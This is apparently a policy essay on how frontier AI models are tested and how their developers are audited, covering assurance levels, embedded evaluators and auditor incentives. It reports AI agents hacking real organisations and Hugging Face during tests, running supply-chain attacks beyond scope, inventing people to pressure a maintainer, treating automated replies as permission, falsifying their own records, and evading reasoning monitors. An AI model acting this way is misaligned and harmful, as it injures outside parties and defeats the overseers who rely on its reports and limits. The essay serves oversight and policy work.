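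METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning could imply that no test result counts in a model's favour. METR says the evidence has to come from deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

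Tests of the same model's behaviour can give very different results, as two tests of OpenAI's Astra show. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted in the surrounding test machinery an extra copy of the answer that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol, another model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. AISI put the models in a simulated internet and measured how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software other people rely on, against targets outside their assignment. Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

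So Astra was the safer model in one test and the more dangerous in the other, and both results may be correct. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of what it starts. OpenAI's training had also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

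AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its result. This could distort the figure in either direction, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects it is being tested, or attack more freely if it concludes that nobody is real. Tests are also hard to disguise. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

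### Tests that reached real systems

A realistic test of hacking ability gives a capable model real tools and a strong incentive to use them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been working on difficult ExploitGym problems. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests, which ran in a third party's environment that had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet. In August two independent testers reported further cases involving models from both companies, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

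AISI, one of those testers, has published a detailed account. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

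The agents in AISI's test reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Both practices were common. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, so AISI's security staff noticed the activity only on 28 July, through general monitoring. They stopped all runs within about an hour.

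Testers have since tightened their rules. AISI's staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. OpenAI has introduced isolated testing environments and tighter limits on network access and tools. It has also introduced monitors that read Astra's reasoning during training and evaluation and can prompt staff to intervene.

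These measures have drawbacks and gaps. An agent without internet access can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so the test may understate its ability. The missing connection may also reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Astra could sometimes evade them when OpenAI asked it to. Set-up errors also still happen, such as the faulty router in Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had kept the internet off for all of those runs, so the models could not reach anyone's real systems from there.

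### What a law can ask evaluations to prove

Evaluations can support a legal claim that a model did a specified thing under specified conditions. If a statute required extra safeguards once a model took over a hardened test network without human help, the Zero Energy results would settle whether it applied to each of the two Astra models. If the statute instead referred to models that "can reliably break into well-defended companies", there could be a long argument over whether the same results met that description. Evaluations can also establish that a particular attack defeats a particular safeguard, that one model did better than another on the same test, and that a developer did the testing it promised.

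Current evaluations cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability under every method of elicitation, that it will behave in use as it did in tests, or that its chance of causing a catastrophe is below some very small number. A certificate that called a model "safe" without qualification would imply all three.

The law should therefore treat good and bad results differently. A bad result can be enough to trigger duties, unless the developer shows the test was faulty. A good result should support only a limited permission, such as release with continued monitoring, and that permission should lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or when testers find better methods. Developers could fairly object that they can never prove a model safe under such a rule. The practical answer is to set a fixed amount of testing, as in the earlier example of ten testers with 200 hours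 each, and to specify the testers' tools and computation.

If a rule requires a fixed amount of testing, organisations may also do no more than that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they run an assessment only to satisfy the law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries more that companies will test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Her worry seems more pressing while developers can choose how thoroughly to test, but a statute could address both by setting a minimum and letting outside testers go beyond it when early results give them reason to.

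## What an audit adds to an evaluation

A test can show what a model does, but an auditor has to examine the company to find out whether it stores the model securely and listens to its own safety staff.

Miles Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verifying the developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both need deep, secure access. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and some of his co-authors belong to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since agreed to work inside developers.

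### Testing a model, verifying a claim, judging a company

In the earlier example, a model must refuse 99 of 100 dangerous requests. Counting the refusals tests the model. To verify the developer's claim, the auditor checks whether the developer left out bad runs. To judge the company, the auditor asks what staff would have done about a failing score and who had the power to stop the release.

METR checked Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A test score alone could not settle the disagreement, which was partly about how Anthropic applied its own rule.

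A developer can fail an audit even if its model passes every test and the test report is accurate. In a hypothetical case, outside testers spend a month on a new chatbot, and it refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. An auditor then asks for the company's records and finds that engineers loosened the chatbot's filter two weeks after the tests because customers had complained. The auditor also finds that a version with no filter works as a coding agent inside the company, with permission to change the company's software. Forty contractors can copy the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it elsewhere. An executive approved the release the day before she received the test report.

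Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. The loosened filter, the internal agent and the exposed weights would each lead to such an error. Another such error can arise when parts that are safe separately are combined. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out as an agent that receives the task in small, harmless-looking steps.

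The Hugging Face attack had a similar cause. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. In July, agents running on Sol and on an unreleased OpenAI model found one another through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The weakness was in OpenAI's internal set-up, so a test of Sol alone was unlikely to find it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem. Apollo markets itself as an embedded evaluator, but it seems to be right on this point.

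### An argument the auditor can check

A safety case helps an auditor with unrestricted access decide where to look. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes roughly this form. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

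Each claim gives an auditor something to check. Claim 5 depends partly on the monitors that watch how models behave inside the company, so an auditor can try to get past them. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor reading the August report could ask whether Anthropic had fixed them.

The auditor can also check the logic. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments for this, and rates the danger as "unlikely" under two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" under the other two. Several moderate arguments can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If models behave well because they recognise tests, Anthropic's latest alignment tests and its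 good experience with earlier models could both be misleading. Anthropic lists this evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument, so the auditor needs to judge how far the four arguments could fail together.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it, so it contains no claims about dangers that nobody at the company thought of. Anthropic's Claim 7 is that its threat analysis is sufficient, which is probably the hardest claim to check from the company's own documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' claims. That is a sensible starting point, provided the auditor can add claims the developer left out.

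### The four assurance levels

Financial auditors have long had trouble with an "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this in AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. The level rates the evidence rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

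| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with filters on and off; written statements; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
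| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; short-notice inspections of buildings; tests of the chips | Several million dollars a year |

The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. But the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, so the company could defeat the audit by lying. For example, it could supply a more cautious model than the one its customers use, or leave a failed test out of the records it provides.

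An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff about how they really make decisions, and compares statistical signatures of the audited model and the one on sale, which should expose a swapped model. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A company could defeat the audit by training a second model on computers that never appear in the records it hands over.

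AAL-3 makes that much harder through compute accounting, which tracks what the company's computing power was used for. A large secret training run would leave a gap in the accounts. The auditors have to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A company would have to deceive them by corrupting the monitoring, for example by altering the software that reports chip activity, or by getting several parties to collude.

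At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can. They destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and several teams that share no tools or suppliers check the same facts. They also offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computers. A company could still cheat undetected by using an evasion technique that the system's designers did not anticipate or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

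Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, which they thought feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. "Most advanced" could mean companies that had built, within the past year, a system less than three months behind the best. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

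AAL-1 is useful for catching honest mistakes. It looks too weak as the basis for a law with large fines, because such fines give companies a strong reason to hide failures.

### What auditors need to see

Model outputs are the easiest thing for developers to share, but auditors testing capabilities need a version of the model without safeguards, which would be dangerous if it leaked. If the developer can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose secure testing environments that protect both the model and the tests. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried one with Anthropic and AISI using chips with sealed areas, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

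Access to a model's internals lets auditors look for abilities or intentions that don't show up in its answers. It also raises the risk that someone will steal the weights and run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Auditors can reduce this risk by working in the developer's offices on monitored computers. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

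Training records can show whether a developer trained a model on the test questions or ran undisclosed projects. They also contain some of the developer's most valuable trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and use "clean teams", whose members see the secret files but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. Another option is to divide the audit so that no one person sees everything. Privacy law and export controls may still prevent some auditors from seeing some files.

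Employees can tell an auditor things that the company's files leave out, if they feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, which would not help auditors much unless they covered conversations with them.

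Internal deployment is a developer's own use of its models, often months before release and with wider permissions than customers get. Auditors need logs of what these models did and which monitors were running. Companies may be more reluctant to give access to these logs than to anything else, because the logs can reveal unreleased abilities to rivals. When a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Without such a rule, a developer could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

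### Outside reviews of risk reports

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. However, they counted METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Besides the report, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees.

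METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR had seen five passages omitted from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. A review of this kind can find gaps in a developer's reasoning but can't establish that the report's facts are true.

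### The Hugging Face investigation

After the July attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, work in its offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw. The investigators had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of records because they had pointed out that the earlier set was incomplete.

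OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to fix the problems. Excluding the training incidents is probably the most serious of these limits. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

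In about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined, an agent had falsified part of its own record, though only on a small scale. There was also far too much material to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The assurance levels mostly concern deception by the company, but an auditor of AI agents also has to consider that the system under audit may have edited the evidence.

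### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and have continuing access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first, although the two already do business together.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't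 veto what this team publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later and shows how extensive such access can be. METR spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and it interviewed and polled staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one year and that AI caused most of the acceleration.

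Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The assessment began in August, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

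This work looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1 in access and duration. But it examined one question, and an AAL-2 audit would look at the company's safety practices much more broadly.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, depending on the task, they may see versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible.

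Their assignments are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish results. This work may well be valuable, but it sounds more like joint research than an audit.

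Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

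Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the evaluators lack the access to colleagues' messages that most employees have. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is useful because, if it reports no problems at the end, readers will be able to see how thoroughly it was allowed to investigate.

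### How many auditors there are

No accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors was operating when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and they recommended creating one. Without an agreed qualification, there is no reliable count of qualified auditors. CNBC describes "a handful of small third-party groups", most of them non-profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have named six evaluators between them. METR works with both companies and is investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, much of the industry's outside scrutiny probably misses it too.

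Money may be less of a constraint than people, at least for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the estimated $1 million each, although METR also has to fund its research. The cost estimates may be too low. Excluding salaries, the Hugging Face investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is about what Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

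Large developers can easily afford these sums. New York's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost a company of that size 0.2 percent of its revenue. It is harder to find people who understand model training, computer security and biological weapons, and few organisations have expertise in all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the specialist parts, so that one team of biologists could serve several audits.

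## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that wants an outside assessment usually picks the assessor, pays at least part of the cost, decides which files and models the assessor may see, and chooses whether to invite the same people back. Each of these powers can change what an audit concludes, even when nobody lies.

### How honest auditors reach convenient conclusions

Suppose five competent auditors would estimate the yearly chance of a serious safeguard failure at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent. They differ because the evidence leaves room for judgement. A company that has read their earlier reports can guess which auditor will give the lowest estimate and hire that one. The auditor sincerely believes the 2 percent figure, but the public sees only that estimate when the average of the five is 5 percent.

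An auditor on a tight fixed fee runs fewer tests and so tends to find fewer faults. An auditor may also do other business with the company it audits. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal, earned about $25 million from Enron for audit work and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. It was partly checking its own advice, and a harsh audit could have cost it both incomes. Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a similar but milder worry, because the two companies already did business together.

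A company that controls access can influence a report without editing it. Because of the dates OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators could describe the attack accurately and still be unable to determine whether earlier training had encouraged it.

An auditor's hope of being hired again mostly affects the tone of its report. If a finding is ambiguous, the auditor can write "we found no clear evidence of a problem" or "we could not rule out a problem". Both may be true, but the first is gentler and makes the client more likely to hire the auditor again.

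A developer with good safeguards has some reason to want a strict auditor, because a strict audit is more convincing than a lenient one if readers can tell them apart. METR found flaws in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the company still gave it much wider access seven months later. But a company with something to hide has reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator.

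The written rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false readings could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

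Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
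- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other 240 plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same engineers repeat readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

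Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

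Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm reported more truthfully when a central fund paid it and engineers might repeat its measurements, so better auditors do not explain the result.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If firms still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to skip it.

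For the 240 plants under the old rules, repeat business was already limited and auditors could lose their certificates. A legislature that adopted only those two protections for AI would be copying an arrangement in which 29 percent of audits produced false passes.

### From smokestacks to models

Honest reporting depended heavily on who paid the auditor and who checked the work. This finding carries over best to AI, because there is no obvious reason why software engineers should be less susceptible to these incentives than environmental engineers. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports, with penalties as severe as cutting off a plant's electricity. More truthful audits of AI developers would probably change little if nobody acted on them.

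The re-checks are harder to copy for AI audits. Two engineers who sample the same outlet with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two teams that test a model's hacking ability may get very different results because one gave the model better tools. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for matching the team that re-checks their work, including its mistakes. A second team could still usefully repeat the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the developer tested the version it sells and whether the logs are complete.

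Frontier AI also has far fewer auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while frontier AI has a handful, some of which specialise in a single danger. When only two or three firms are qualified, choosing one at random does little to stop a company from predicting which it will get. If only five developers had an audit each year and each audit had a 20 percent chance of a re-check, about a third of years would pass without any re-checks. With so few audits, it makes sense to repeat part of every one.

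Access is probably the largest difference. A Gujarat auditor needed about a day on site each season, while an auditor at an AI developer needs much deeper access, which the company controls. A developer might well cooperate less with an auditor it did not choose. Central payment would also change less than it did in Gujarat, because donations already cover part of the cost of AI assessment. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their trial is a strong reason to distrust audits that companies buy for themselves, but it gives less reason to expect Gujarat's remedy to work for AI without changes.

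### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried mandatory audits of AI systems, with poor results. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary online. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a lower ratio.

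Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

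These figures don't prove that most employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does. Two companies could use identical software and reach opposite answers. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, unaware or hiding something, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

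The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may have been rational, because a published bad ratio could help the plaintiff in a discrimination suit, which would be far more expensive than the fine for not posting. On one reading of the law, that fine is at most $547,500 a year for a continuing violation. Employers got no legal protection in return for publishing a bad result.

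For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, who described weaknesses at nearly every stage. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the "independent" auditor. Auditors struggled to get data from the companies that made the software, because the law placed duties only on the employers that used it. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick data "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split.

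The city's enforcement did little to correct this. New York State's comptroller examined that enforcement in December 2025, and *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the results. City officials had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent never reached the responsible department.

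An AI safety law can avoid some of these faults fairly easily. Thresholds based on computation and revenue leave a developer much less room to argue that it is exempt, and placing the duty on the developer makes the company that has the data responsible. Unpublished audits need more care, because an independent auditor is little use to the public if the client can withhold the report. In Gujarat, auditors' reports went to the regulator as well as the plant, but about three in ten plants still filed no audit, some of them claiming to be exempt.

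### Boeing's in-house inspectors

Before the 737 MAX crashes, American aviation went further and let manufacturers use their own employees as inspectors. Those who represented the Federal Aviation Administration at Boeing depended on the company for their salaries and promotions, which helps explain the pressure many of them reported. They had more to lose than an outside auditor, who can look for another client, because offending a manager could end their careers.

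The delegation had a practical reason, since an agency that can't afford enough experts of its own has to rely on the company's. According to Brundage and colleagues, managers who prioritized the manufacturer's schedule often overruled technical experts who raised concerns, and an investigation later described "an environment of mistrust". The 2020 aviation safety act limited Boeing's power to certify safety-critical systems itself and strengthened whistleblower protections.

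Embedded evaluators at AI developers are in a better position than Boeing's inspectors, because another organisation employs them. But they spend months alongside the people whose work they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in their own study the right incentives made auditors more truthful. An organisation that embeds evaluators could reduce the risk of bias by rotating them and having colleagues who never enter the developer's offices review their conclusions.

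### What evaluators say about their own position

The AI evaluators who have spoken about these pressures mostly worry about losing access. METR's Rif Saurous told the California Senate in October 2026 that auditors face "soft pressure" because they want developers to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but evaluators have little to gain from admitting that they hold back, which makes the admission more believable.

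Neither statement gives an example of an evaluator softening or omitting a finding, and such cases would be hard to document from outside. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure and add that developers take part voluntarily and are in a strong position to negotiate the terms.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They urged developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several groups the same access as a developer's own safety staff. If the developer then dropped its harshest critic, the other groups could notice and say so. But the developer would still choose the evaluators,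 and every group would still want to be invited back.

### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | Power it takes from the company | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the state | Choosing a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one | Control over access |
| A levy in place of fees | Rewarding or punishing through payment | The choice of auditor, unless the state assigns one |
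| Cooling-off periods | Offering the auditor's staff a job | Repeat contracts |
| Publication rights | Burying or rewriting a report | Control over what the auditor sees |
| Protection for good-faith research | Threatening outsiders who test public products | Secrecy of internal models and files |
| Loss of licence | None directly, but the auditor has more to lose | All of the company's powers, if nobody re-checks the audits |

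In the nearest AI equivalent of the Gujarat package, the state would assign auditors, a levy would fund their fees, and a second team would repeat part of each audit. The auditors would also need a legal right to see the developer's files, because a developer that controls access could otherwise obstruct them.

California's expert panel moved partway towards this in November 2026. It proposed licensing auditors, who could lose their licences if they lacked independence or technical expertise, but advised California only to "consider" having officials assign evaluations. This caution is understandable, because a state government may want to protect a large local employer or punish an unpopular one, and its officials may not know which auditors are good. Drawing auditors at random from a list of those licensed would limit both problems, though it would make little difference until the list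 is longer. Developers could be allowed to object on narrow grounds, such as an auditor's work for a competitor.

The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service meant to widen access to AI. Companies would still pay their auditors directly, so the surcharge would not make auditors more independent, and it would give companies a small extra reason to buy less auditing.

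A true levy would collect money from all developers and pay auditors from the common fund, whatever they found. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money in this way. She compares the current arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding too. Gujarat's experience suggests that whoever runs the fund must set fees high enough to pay for the work.

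Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and the businesses that buy AI systems. They favour studying insurers closely, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But insurers care mainly about losses they have agreed to cover, and the worst AI disasters would probably exceed any policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research and endorse no single payment model, which is fair given how little evidence exists beyond Gujarat.

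Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, because an auditor may go easy on former colleagues or a future employer. California's AB 1405, the law that creates the register of AI auditors, also has independence rules. In a field this small, a long waiting period would shut out some of the few people who understand how developers train their models. A ban on auditing one's own former team, together with public disclosure of past jobs, would exclude fewer of them.

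Publication rights are easier to grant, and Anthropic's October terms for METR already largely provide them. A statute could go further by requiring the auditor to send the full report to a regulator and the company at the same time. The company could then ask for redactions in the public version without controlling what the government knows.

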